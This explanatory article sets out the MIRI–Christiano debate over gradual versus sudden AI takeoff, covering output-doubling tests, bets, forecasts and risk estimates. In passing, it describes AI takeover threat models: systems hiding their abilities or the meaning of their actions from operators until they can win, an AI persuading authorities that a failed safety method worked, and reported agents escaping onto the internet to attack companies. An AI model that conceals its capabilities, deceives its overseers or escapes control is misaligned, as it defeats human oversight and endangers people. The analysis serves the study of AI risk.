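# How MIRI and Paul Christiano disagree about the course of AI development

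## Who disagrees, about what, and where they agree

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have long disagreed about how AI will go from having modest effects on the world to transforming or controlling it. This disagreement is called the takeoff debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expect one abrupt step to be decisive in that transition. Paul Christiano, who has led AI safety work at the company OpenAI and in the US government, expects a steep climb in which each large step follows a somewhat smaller one. Both men think AI could permanently strip humanity of control over its own future, but they disagree about what the world will look like in the months and years before that becomes possible.

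### The terms

Writers on the subject call this period the *takeoff*. In a *gradual takeoff*, which many of them call "slow", "soft" or "continuous", somewhat weaker systems are already in use and changing things before the most powerful ones appear. In a *sudden takeoff* (also called "fast", "hard", "discontinuous" or "foom"), no system nearly as powerful is in use before the decisive one appears.

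*Timelines* are estimates of when powerful AI will arrive, which is a separate question from how suddenly it will arrive. Suppose Ada expects AI to do a tenth of the world's scientific research in 2028, half in 2030 and nearly all in 2032. She has short timelines but expects a gradual takeoff. Ben expects AI to remain a handy office tool until 2055, when one laboratory switches on a system that can overpower every government within a week. He has long timelines but expects a sudden takeoff.

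Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether a "slow" takeoff means that AI changes the world sooner or later. Christiano argued in 2018 that it means sooner, because strong systems are at work before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at almost everything) exists. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually place the large effects later, counted from today. Christiano was instead counting back from the arrival of superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 on either view, the world changes earlier on the gradual view, say in 2035. But the date people expect depends on their theory of intelligence. Someone who thinks a single discovery could unlock superintelligence may expect it in 2030, and then the world changes earlier on the sudden view.

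*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI improving AI, with each improvement speeding up the next. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), a report on a lecture by Christiano, describes it more concretely as AI systems that design, train and deploy their own more capable successors.

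### The people

Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, co-founded MIRI in 2000 under another name. He has argued for about two decades that a machine much smarter than people would by default kill them. Nate Soares came to MIRI from software engineering, went on to lead it, and co-wrote with Yudkowsky the book that brought their case to general readers. In this debate, "MIRI's view" means what these two have written, especially Yudkowsky, and others who have worked there may not share it.

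Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback there. In this method, which modern chatbots depend on, people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. According to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it, but the Alignment Research Center is now his primary job. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he puts the centre's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

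In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The foundation said that in his government role he will recuse himself from model evaluations and from everything to do with OpenAI. He said he spoke only for himself in the interviews and lectures that followed.

### The exchange since 2008

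The argument began before Christiano joined it. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky held that a single project could set off rapid self-improvement and get ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected many firms and projects to share in the growth, as in earlier economic transitions.

Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" followed in February 2018 and put the gradual view in a testable form, based on how long the world economy takes to double. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in a text chat, then debated it with Christiano. Starting that November, MIRI published this and several related conversations. The discussions also led to a bet about a mathematics olympiad.

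In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. Christiano replied within weeks in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", which lists nineteen agreements followed by a larger number of disagreements. He says the disagreements are "mostly stated without argument", so the reply is very good evidence of what he believed but weaker evidence that he was right.

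Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A year later, they and Duncan Sabien looked back on it in a post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). Their recap starts with coding agents that could automate hours-long software tasks, then covers the discovery in March 2026 that an Anthropic model could hack at the level of a nation state, and ends with the summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out onto the internet and began attacking other companies.

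Christiano had meanwhile published little in recent years, as Wiblin remarked when introducing Christiano's November 2026 lectures. That changed with the board appointment, and much of what he has said since is relevant to takeoff.

### The two positions

Yudkowsky thinks that general intelligence has something like a core, a compact set of mechanisms that works across very many domains once found. In his view, natural selection found it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, through rather few genetic changes. AI developers may build plenty of useful but shallower systems before they find it too. Yudkowsky accepts that the decisive system will have technical ancestors, but he does not think they must have had a proportionate effect on the world. Some will fall just short of a threshold that matters, regulators will hold up others for years, and a system able to plot against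 its operators would have reason to hide its abilities until it could win. He therefore expects the world economy to grow at roughly its usual rate until everything ends abruptly. He has sketched ways this might happen inside a laboratory, but he objects when readers treat any one of them as the basis of his view.

Christiano thinks that developers and investors work directly to make AI more useful, and that technologies developed this way tend to improve continuously, though sometimes very steeply. He expects very powerful AI to transform the world before incredibly powerful AI exists. In 2022 he wrote that by the time any system could overpower humanity with molecular nanotechnology (Yudkowsky's frequent example), other AI systems will either have killed people in more mundane ways or have radically advanced human research. He expects AI to improve itself by doing research and development,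 much as human engineers improve it, and to get gradually better at this, with no special moment at which it becomes "smart enough to improve itself".

The dispute is thus about the period before superintelligence. Christiano called Yudkowsky's confidence in sharp capability gains "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and found the more detailed claims about hard thresholds much less plausible still. The answer matters because if strong but not yet lethal systems come first, people can study their failures and use the systems for alignment research. Otherwise, whatever people have worked out beforehand has to work on the first attempt.

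In November 2026, Christiano named his most obvious error as a forecaster: "things have moved way faster than I anticipated" (quoted in Zvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). In September he had warned that AI could soon fully automate AI research and set off a rapid "intelligence explosion", according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He said six months of that could bring more algorithmic progress than the near-decade since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people* reports that he forecast full automation in anywhere from several months to several years.

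In all this he concedes a point about pace and dates, but he probably hasn't come to expect a sudden takeoff. The process he describes starts from AI systems that already do a growing share of the research, and he cites data consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the preceding six to twelve months. In a gradual takeoff, researchers should be able to measure a doubling like that while it happens. But he also thinks it is urgent to find out whether the world is three, six or twelve months from AI that could overthrow a government. A gradual takeoff that short may not feel very different from a sudden one to a legislature or a safety team.

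### What both accept

The nineteen agreements of 2022 make the later alarm less surprising. Christiano wrote the list himself, and Yudkowsky did not co-sign it, but it shows how much someone who expects a gradual takeoff can concede.

Christiano agrees with MIRI that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and he thinks this is much likelier than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technology. He also agrees that if somebody had incredibly powerful unaligned systems running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of the future. He thinks the end could look like an abrupt "coup", with little opportunity for resistance, and complains that people keep replacing this possibility with duller stories. Giving AI control of military robots might speed up a coup, but he estimates that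 it would happen less than a year sooner in a world where killer robots are everywhere and AI controls everything than in one where AI only does research.

AI systems could seize power abruptly even after their capabilities had grown gradually and in plain view for years. Christiano expects the buildup to be visible beforehand. Yudkowsky expects either that there will be nothing to see until the takeover itself, or that people will see the buildup and nobody will act on it.

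Christiano expects AI to transform the world quickly, although he is known as the proponent of "slow" takeoff. He wrote that the transition from AI having a large impact to an unrecognisably transformed world is "more likely to be years than decades", with a real chance that it takes months. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman and sees no strong technological hurdle that would make progress pause near the human level. He thinks AI's share of the world's intellectual work could go from a tiny minority to a large majority in a few years. His disagreement on these points is with the wider intellectual world, which he thinks wildly overestimates how long the transition will take.

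Christiano also doesn't count on gradual change to alert people to the danger. He thought dangerous systems could plausibly exist soon, and doubted that a strong consensus about them would form before they posed a meaningful existential risk every year. In his words, there is "not necessarily any 'fire alarm'", meaning an event that makes it socially acceptable to take a danger seriously. He thought social and political pressure pulls discussion towards how AI shifts power between groups of people, and that even those who worry about accidents drift towards the less outlandish ones. If a consensus did form, he thought the response could well be useless, because an agreement not to build powerful AI needs a kind of geopolitical coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to defect was much smaller. In 2019 he put the odds that humanity would rise to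 such a challenge at 50–50, and the COVID pandemic lowered his estimate. He sounded no more hopeful in an interview published on 16 November 2026 (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), where he said that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go badly wrong.

The remaining agreements concern alignment as a technical problem, and several are bleak. People normally solve technical problems by trying something, watching it fail and fixing it. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial incentives will not force anyone to solve it until it is too late. Christiano also accepted three claims about training.

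- Probably no reward function that developers could physically build, and optimise with today's training methods, is one that people would be happy to see an arbitrarily smart AI maximise as hard as it can. (A reward function is the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training.)
- Training a system to maximise a reward does not in general produce a system that is internally motivated by that reward. Past some level of ability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training, because good behaviour there preserves their influence over the world.
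- A system learns an accurate model of its surroundings more reliably than it learns a habit such as "generally being nice". Even if the training examples are all of people trying to be nice, the system is likely in the end to learn whatever process really produced the examples.

Christiano added that no existing alignment plan had a particularly high chance of working without a lot of revision, that many projects called alignment research make no progress on the key difficulties, and that there is no guarantee the problem can be solved. He advised against assuming that alignment is easy just because things otherwise look doomed. Yudkowsky shares most of these views. On alignment, they disagree about how much researchers can learn from experiments before the *critical try*, the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity.

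By late 2026 both sides were also citing the same events. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yudkowsky and colleagues list the attack among the signs of the year. In their summary of Christiano's lectures, Christiano and Wiblin describe it as following almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully.

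### How likely each side thinks catastrophe is

Christiano gave his fullest estimate on 9 November 2026, in the first of the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. He called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and as easily as they could. He hoped for a much lower figure because he did not expect them to take the very fastest path, but he thought the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He said he had no quantitative model and no reference class, so any number was a subjective opinion.

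A week later he told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Dividing the first figure by the second doesn't give the chance that superintelligence would lead to a takeover, because only the second assumes that nobody slows down.

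These dates are much sooner than Christiano's earlier ones. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview from before Christiano's government post, Patel summarised his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Patel's summary does not define the event, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible definition would explain the whole shift.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict, without hedging or giving a probability, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. They consider this outcome much easier to predict than when or how it will come about. Their thesis does not strictly require a sudden takeoff, since it could also hold if superintelligence followed ten years of visible upheaval. By 2022, Yudkowsky evidently thought humanity's overall odds of survival were very low.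 Christiano wrote that year that even a historically unusual success in AI policy was much more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was.

Christiano's view of what would happen if superintelligence were built has since moved close to MIRI's. In September 2026 he wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment," he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether more robust alignment will come in time. Christiano thinks it might, partly from AI systems doing the research during the intelligence explosion, though Patel reports that he gives no single current approach better than even odds.

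He therefore asks for something narrower than a ban on building superintelligence, which is that developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He thinks that protection would take at least months to put in place, and possibly six to twelve. He conceded that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

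## Whether AI will transform the economy before it becomes dangerous

Christiano says that AI will change the world before it can overpower it. To make this testable, he measured change in "Takeoff Speeds" by world output, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world's economies produce. He predicted that there would be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and similarly an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. A takeoff counts as gradual if it meets this condition and sudden otherwise.

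Christiano thought economic output was also a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He argued that before any AI can raise economic growth to 100% a year, somebody will have AI that can raise it to perhaps 50%, probably years earlier.

### What the test requires

An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, since the fourth root of 2 is about 1.19. Doubling in eight years requires annual growth of about 9%, in two years about 41%, and in one year 100%. At the 3–4% growth that has been usual since 2010, the world economy doubles roughly every twenty years.

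The table shows two invented economies. Both have grown at 3% for years and start from an output of 100 at the end of 2030.

| Year | Growth, path A | Output, path A | Growth, path B | Output, path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 6% | 106 | 3% | 103 |
| 2032 | 10% | 117 | 4% | 107 |
| 2033 | 14% | 133 | 4% | 111 |
| 2034 | 19% | 158 | 5% | 117 |
| 2035 | 25% | 198 | 6% | 124 |
| 2036 | 35% | 267 | 9% | 135 |
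| 2037 | 60% | 427 | 30% | 176 |
| 2038 | 110% | 897 | 150% | 439 |

Path A passes the test because its output more than doubles in four years, from 117 at the end of 2032 to 267 at the end of 2036, before it first doubles in a single year. Path B fails because its output grows by at most 58% over any four years before 2038. But people can get some warning about AI even in an economy that fails the test. On path B, growth of 30% in 2037 would be far above anything in the modern statistics for the world economy.

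An economy can also pass the test, by doubling over four years before it first doubles in one, and still feel abrupt to live in. A commenter on the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* worked through a simple case in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total goes from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of human output, so the total almost doubled over those four years, and a little growth in human output is enough for a pass. Without that growth, the economy grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in those years, so economists would see perhaps two clearly strange years before the one in which everything doubles. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the economy would grow by only about half in the four years before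 the doubling, and it would fail the test.

Christiano meant the threshold to be faster than anything in the historical record. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, searched estimates of past output for any doubling that was not preceded by a doubling over a period four times as long. It found two, both around the time people took up farming. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong about the record, but he doubts the estimates for that period and expects revisions to smooth out the jumps.

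The table also shows why the two men disagree about whether a slow takeoff brings larger effects "sooner". If the first one-year doubling is fixed at 2038, output in 2036 is about twice as high on path A as on path B. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky called Christiano's way of putting it "disingenuous". Someone who expects path B would usually date its jump several years earlier, perhaps to 2032, and output would then be higher on path B from that point on.

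### Why Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend

Yudkowsky does not predict Path B either. Christiano had described the opposing view as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% until everyone falls over dead within seconds, so growth never reaches 3,000%. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as that one-year doubling.

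He gave several reasons, most often regulation. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save only 23 hours. He thought the costs of aircraft and medical technology were mainly regulatory, and that building houses was in effect illegal whether people or machines did it. Flawless machine translation might arrive years before general AI, he argued, but it would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place because they have nothing to do with language. He said governments that wanted to double output could already do so by opening their borders and allowing construction, but they don't.

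He concluded from this that small amounts of cleverness fail in the economy, and that only amounts large enough to get round the rules succeed. He gave the example of e-gold, an early digital currency. A version that worked 10% better would still have been illegal, so somebody had to invent Bitcoin, which regulators could not easily stop. He asked where this left room for a general AI boom without an AI "literally revolutionary enough to overthrow governments".

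He also thought that the dangerous system might never be a product, because research prototypes are well ahead of anything on sale. In his example, the company that ends the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car. He thought that heavy investment in AI need not reach the decisive idea early. The field might receive a trillion dollars while somebody spends $1 billion on the key approach before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. The Wright brothers' spending was likewise a tiny part of all spending on machines for travel. He thought Christiano was imagining an economy without secrets, in which every large investor knows which approach leads to powerful AI and how much it will earn.

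This last argument supports his position better than the one about regulation. Slow approval explains why moderately clever AI might not noticeably raise economic output, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in what AI can do. His case for a jump requires the decisive system to be very different from its predecessors, which is a claim about intelligence rather than economics.

### What Christiano says could grow

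Christiano answered that AI could help people make more factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, and computers and everything else that goes into a data centre. He granted that some jurisdictions would refuse to build, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that developed countries all reject open borders, and that their regulators make the same mistakes with "almost perfect precision".

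The comparison with borders is weak in one respect. A country that keeps out migrants gives up income, but one that banned automated factories while a rival grew at 20% a year would also fall behind in exports and weapons, so its government would have much stronger reasons to allow them. That pressure only starts once some country is growing quickly, however, and on Yudkowsky's view there may be no time for others to copy it.

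Much of the early growth Christiano had in mind would need little permission. He thought AI companies could get "pretty seamlessly" to a few hundred billion dollars of revenue a year by redirecting existing technology research budgets. Google alone, he said, was already about 1% of the US economy, and in his scenario it and its peers would grow to 10–20%. This kind of adoption wouldn't require many people to change how they work. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he was betting that spending would reach something more like trillions, largely in the hope of future profit. Steel production might stay flat or even fall while manufacturers put their new capacity into computers.

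Yudkowsky said the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, but he allowed that spending on that scale could itself add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output. He also made an exception for lightly regulated products, and said chatbot companions might be a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years.

Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view, and expect larger jumps in ability, if total research spending on AI jumped from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. He reasoned that a field that suddenly becomes rich still has many cheap improvements left to find, which a field with plenty of money would already have found.

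By the end of the conversation, Yudkowsky had concluded from it that he does not expect anyone to come from nowhere with a hugely profitable model, though he thinks someone could do so with a lethal one. This made the dispute harder to settle, because revenue had been the obvious measure of whether an AI system mattered, and on his view it is a poor measure of the system that matters most.

### The offer of a bet on growth

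Christiano then suggested world economic growth of 10% in a single year "before doom", which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to reach, and wanted to exclude a year that reached 10% only by recovering from a pandemic. He said that 10% growth was possible under his model, but accepted that it would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own.

Yudkowsky and Christiano came back to this in the comments under Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which records a separate bet about a mathematics olympiad. Christiano offered to bet at 25% that real growth would exceed 10% for four consecutive years before 2045, provided both men felt that automation was the cause. Yudkowsky would win as soon as the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first, for instance if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than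 10% the year before. This clause was meant to let Yudkowsky collect his winnings, because his side of any bet on the subject would otherwise win only once everyone was dead.

The offer is easier to win than the original test is to pass, because four years of 10% growth compound to 46%, well short of a doubling. Christiano could therefore win the bet and still see a sudden takeoff by his own definition. The 25% figure may look low for the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, who put the chance of a hard takeoff at 30% in the same post. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports a similar figure of about one third. The deadline probably explains most of the difference, since Christiano then gave only a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040.

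### Whether output is the right thing to measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks the argument about growth is mostly irrelevant. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he proposes watching for the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Growth accelerates once companies have deployed capable AI across the economy, whereas the point of no return comes once an AI system, or a group of people using one, has overcome its opposition. The two may require different abilities and take different lengths of time, so Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims they will happen at the same time.

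Many of Kokotajlo's examples rely on the economy being large and slow to change. Companies need years to design products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. Wars and political takeovers can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. To replace workers across the economy, an AI system has to be cheaper than they are, but a single system that cost a million dollars a day could still be worth running if it guided a political faction from behind the scenes. Such a system might not have to fight. If its developers' safety method had failed, it would only need to help persuade the authorities that the method had worked, and plenty of respected people would probably be saying so already. He also suggests that rival powers could keep their best AI research off the market, so the technology for faster growth would exist without raising economic output.

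His historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and growth only really picked up around 1850. On this reading, if AI is like the industrial revolution but much faster, as Christiano has said, conquest would come before rapid economic growth.

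A commenter disputed the history. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast compared with earlier millennia, and by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. On these figures, the leading economies were already speeding up while they were conquering. The commenter said the modern equivalent would be US output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7. Kokotajlo conceded that the industrial revolution supports his view less than he had thought, but he still considers it plausible that humans could lose control before economic growth accelerates.

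He would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that hold just before the point of no return:

- smaller AI failures have happened, and people could learn from them;
- the leading systems differ from one another, and are not all copies of one model;
- many more people are alarmed about the risk;
- several projects share the lead;
- the world has already become strange, with important things happening fast.

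In two of his scenarios, judging takeoff by these conditions gives a different result from judging it by output. In the first, all the conditions hold, but companies take years to deploy new technology. Meanwhile, an AI overcomes its opposition, and growth later jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period at 30%. That takeoff is slow by his definition but sudden by Christiano's. In the second, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI outmanoeuvres everyone who might stop it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This would be gradual by Christiano's test, even though people had lost control before the growth began.

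I would add a difficulty with the statistics, but it belongs to arithmetic and not to any one author.

Economic output can understate an enormous advance in AI when something else remains scarce. If AI makes goods that account for half the cost of a fixed basket ten times cheaper, and other prices stay the same, the basket costs 55% of its old price and the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If those goods become 10,000 times cheaper, the same money still buys only about twice as much.

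This weakens the test more than it weakens Christiano's wider view. In Kokotajlo's first scenario, people still get the warnings and the time with weaker systems that Christiano expects, and only the growth figures come late. But this also means that ordinary growth is poor evidence of safety.

### The figures up to late 2026

World growth has so far stayed on trend. The clearest change is in investment. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Capital spending is not research spending, and some of it has nothing to do with AI, but the scale fits Christiano's forecast much better than Yudkowsky's doubts about it. The increase is also far smaller than the tenfold jump in a year that would have moved Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view.

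Revenue has grown faster still, from a lower base. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) cites unnamed sources for its figure, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) cites a single source. If both are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, which is approaching the few hundred billion that Christiano thought easy to reach but is far from trillions. Yudkowsky can fairly point out that coding assistants and chatbots are the kind of lightly regulated product he had exempted.

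Adoption by other firms fits his picture better. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Christiano also expected a lag at this stage, so these numbers are only weak evidence against him.

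In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time through 2033. At these odds, the bet breaks even on average if MacAskill's side has a 20% chance of winning. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from recession doesn't count, an exclusion Yudkowsky had also wanted. But a single year of such growth could occur in either kind of takeoff, and even sustained growth of 15% a year would take about five years to double the economy.

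Christiano's test remains unresolved because the world has had neither a four-year doubling nor a one-year doubling. His recent estimates make the test look harder to pass, since he now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Suppose it arrived at the end of 2027 and doubled world output during 2029. For the takeoff to count as gradual, output would have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If it grew about 3% in each of the first two years, it would have to grow about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. Superintelligence might instead take several years to build enough factories and robots to affect output, which would leave time for a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. But the growth would then come too late to be the warning Christiano wanted.

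## Whether a slightly weaker AI has nearly the same effect

Christiano's forecast for world output follows from a broader argument about how people develop technology. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) starts from the observation that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to figure out than the thing itself. For AI, the argument has four steps.

1. Before anyone has an incredibly capable AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one. This assumes that many people are trying, and that no single missing idea separates a system that does nothing from one that does everything.
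2. The slightly worse AI has nearly the same effect, with almost as much economic growth and almost as great a military advantage. This assumes that the world has no threshold at which a little more ability suddenly achieves a great deal more.
3. Somebody has reason to build the weaker AI and use it. If a group can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, Christiano argues, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much for one that could merely transform the world, and collecting six months of absurd profits. This assumes that investors see the opportunity, that the law lets them take it, and that developers can control the AI well enough to profit from it.
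4. The effects therefore arrive in steps, each somewhat larger than the one before. This assumes that people have enough time to put each system to work before the next one appears.

### Where smoothness can fail

Yudkowsky accepts the first step, at least in some sense, but not the rest. In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, his main objection was that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have much less than 10% of the impact. Technology has to produce an ability, which then has to affect the world, and a small difference can matter enormously at either point.

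Yudkowsky gives AlphaGo as an example of ability not improving in step with the underlying technology. The program, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Very little of it was new, counting everything it depended on down to the chips and matrix multiplication, but Yudkowsky says it broke the trend in Go performance. He concludes that an AI with 19 of the 20 insights it needs doesn't automatically have 95% of the intelligence. He says much the same about AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Its ingredients had precedents elsewhere in the field, but he thinks only DeepMind knew how to combine so many of them without an example to copy.

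Other inventions either work or they don't. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer of 1903, but Yudkowsky points out that these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. The first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, had almost managed it an hour earlier, but that was the same pile, not an earlier model. Physicists had already experimented with other nuclear systems, but these produced little net power, and none gave anyone a tenth of a reactor's output.

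Yudkowsky also asks where the earlier cryptocurrency was that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions a year before it. He asks the same about a company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. (He puts the most weight on the step from apes to humans.)

His examples of how a small difference in ability can make a large difference in effect are about AI itself. An AI that could hide 95% of what its actions meant from its operators would have good reason to do nothing, since they would catch it, while an AI that was very certain of hiding everything could act. The two systems might be almost equally capable, yet people might see no harm from the weaker one. Developers can have a similar reason to wait. If they had an AI whose designs for molecular machines were impressive but not good enough to prevent the catastrophe they feared,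 showing it to the world would bring unwelcome attention and little benefit.

Yudkowsky thinks the step about profits also assumes that alignment is easy. Christiano imagines rivals who each have a well-behaved version of the most powerful AI they can build, with none having the kind of lead DeepMind had. Otherwise, someone could have the weaker AI but be unable to use it safely for anything profitable.

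These cases show that small technical differences can have large effects, but not how often they do, which matters more for a forecast. Some of the cases also don't address Christiano's claim, which was that earlier systems could do practically the same thing, only less well. He told Yudkowsky that he had no strong view about whether those systems would contain 90% of the technology. He argued that if an AI can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier there was one that could have done it in a month, and that one would have taken off first. Counting AlphaGo's ingredients doesn't address this argument. The Wright Flyer and the nuclear pile are more relevant, because a machine just short of flight or of a chain reaction doesn't do a slower version of the same thing.

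### Why Christiano thinks jumps happen

Christiano accepts that technologies sometimes improve suddenly, and he thinks spending largely explains when. If little has been spent on a technology, a well-funded newcomer can make years of progress at once. He described AlphaGo as the result of a large laboratory entering a field in which individual programmers had set the record. He said that even this jump was only a few years, and that ruling out another like it doesn't require trillions of dollars of investment. When hundreds of billions of dollars are already going into a technology, pulling far ahead is hard, though still possible.

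Yudkowsky suggested that the decisive AI might start working only after somebody learned the right trick, such as batch normalisation, a method that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano replied that this happens to individual AI projects all the time, but not to the best ones, whose developers have already made the easy improvements. As a rough rule, he would be surprised if a research project produced something worth far more than it cost, but not by a tenfold return in an example chosen because it went well.

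When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion a week later, Christiano described the difference as one between "innovation" and "industry". He said innovations usually start small, and by the time they matter, many people are working on them and progress has become more regular. In his view, the Wright Flyer was a real jump but had little immediate effect. Aeroplanes had to improve a lot before they were important, which is also why so few people were trying to build one in 1903. He thought Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI industry of 2021.

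The atomic bomb is the hardest case for Christiano's view, and he called it the outer limit of what looks plausible. He noted that the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of today's dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He thought that with a few more years and a few more tens of billions, nuclear weapons would have offered a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, but not a totally insane one. Yudkowsky objected that somebody can always find a graph that makes a revolution look like business as usual. Destruction per dollar across the whole arms industry is one such measure, whereas destruction per bomb shows a much larger jump.

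Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, questioned the point about the Wright Flyer when Christiano, Ngo and colleagues took the argument further. He held that a prototype's effect depends on how flight, fission or general intelligence works, and that "first versions are usually poor" is weak evidence about that effect. His objection is fair if somebody knows how the mechanism works. Physicists could calculate what a bomb would do before they built one, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

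Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would see the opportunity in time. That week, the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande had unsettled financial markets, although he had read about them weeks before. If prices can react late and suddenly in a market that almost anyone can enter, he saw little reason to expect investment in AI to arrive early and smoothly. Christiano noted that the wider market had fallen only 1.5% since the previous Friday, after falling 2.5% over two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings around Evergrande itself. But Christiano's argument doesn't require perfect foresight, only that enough investors chase an AI that is already useful. The big technology companies' spending plans for 2026 suggest that they do, although little of that money may be going to the approach that turns out to matter.

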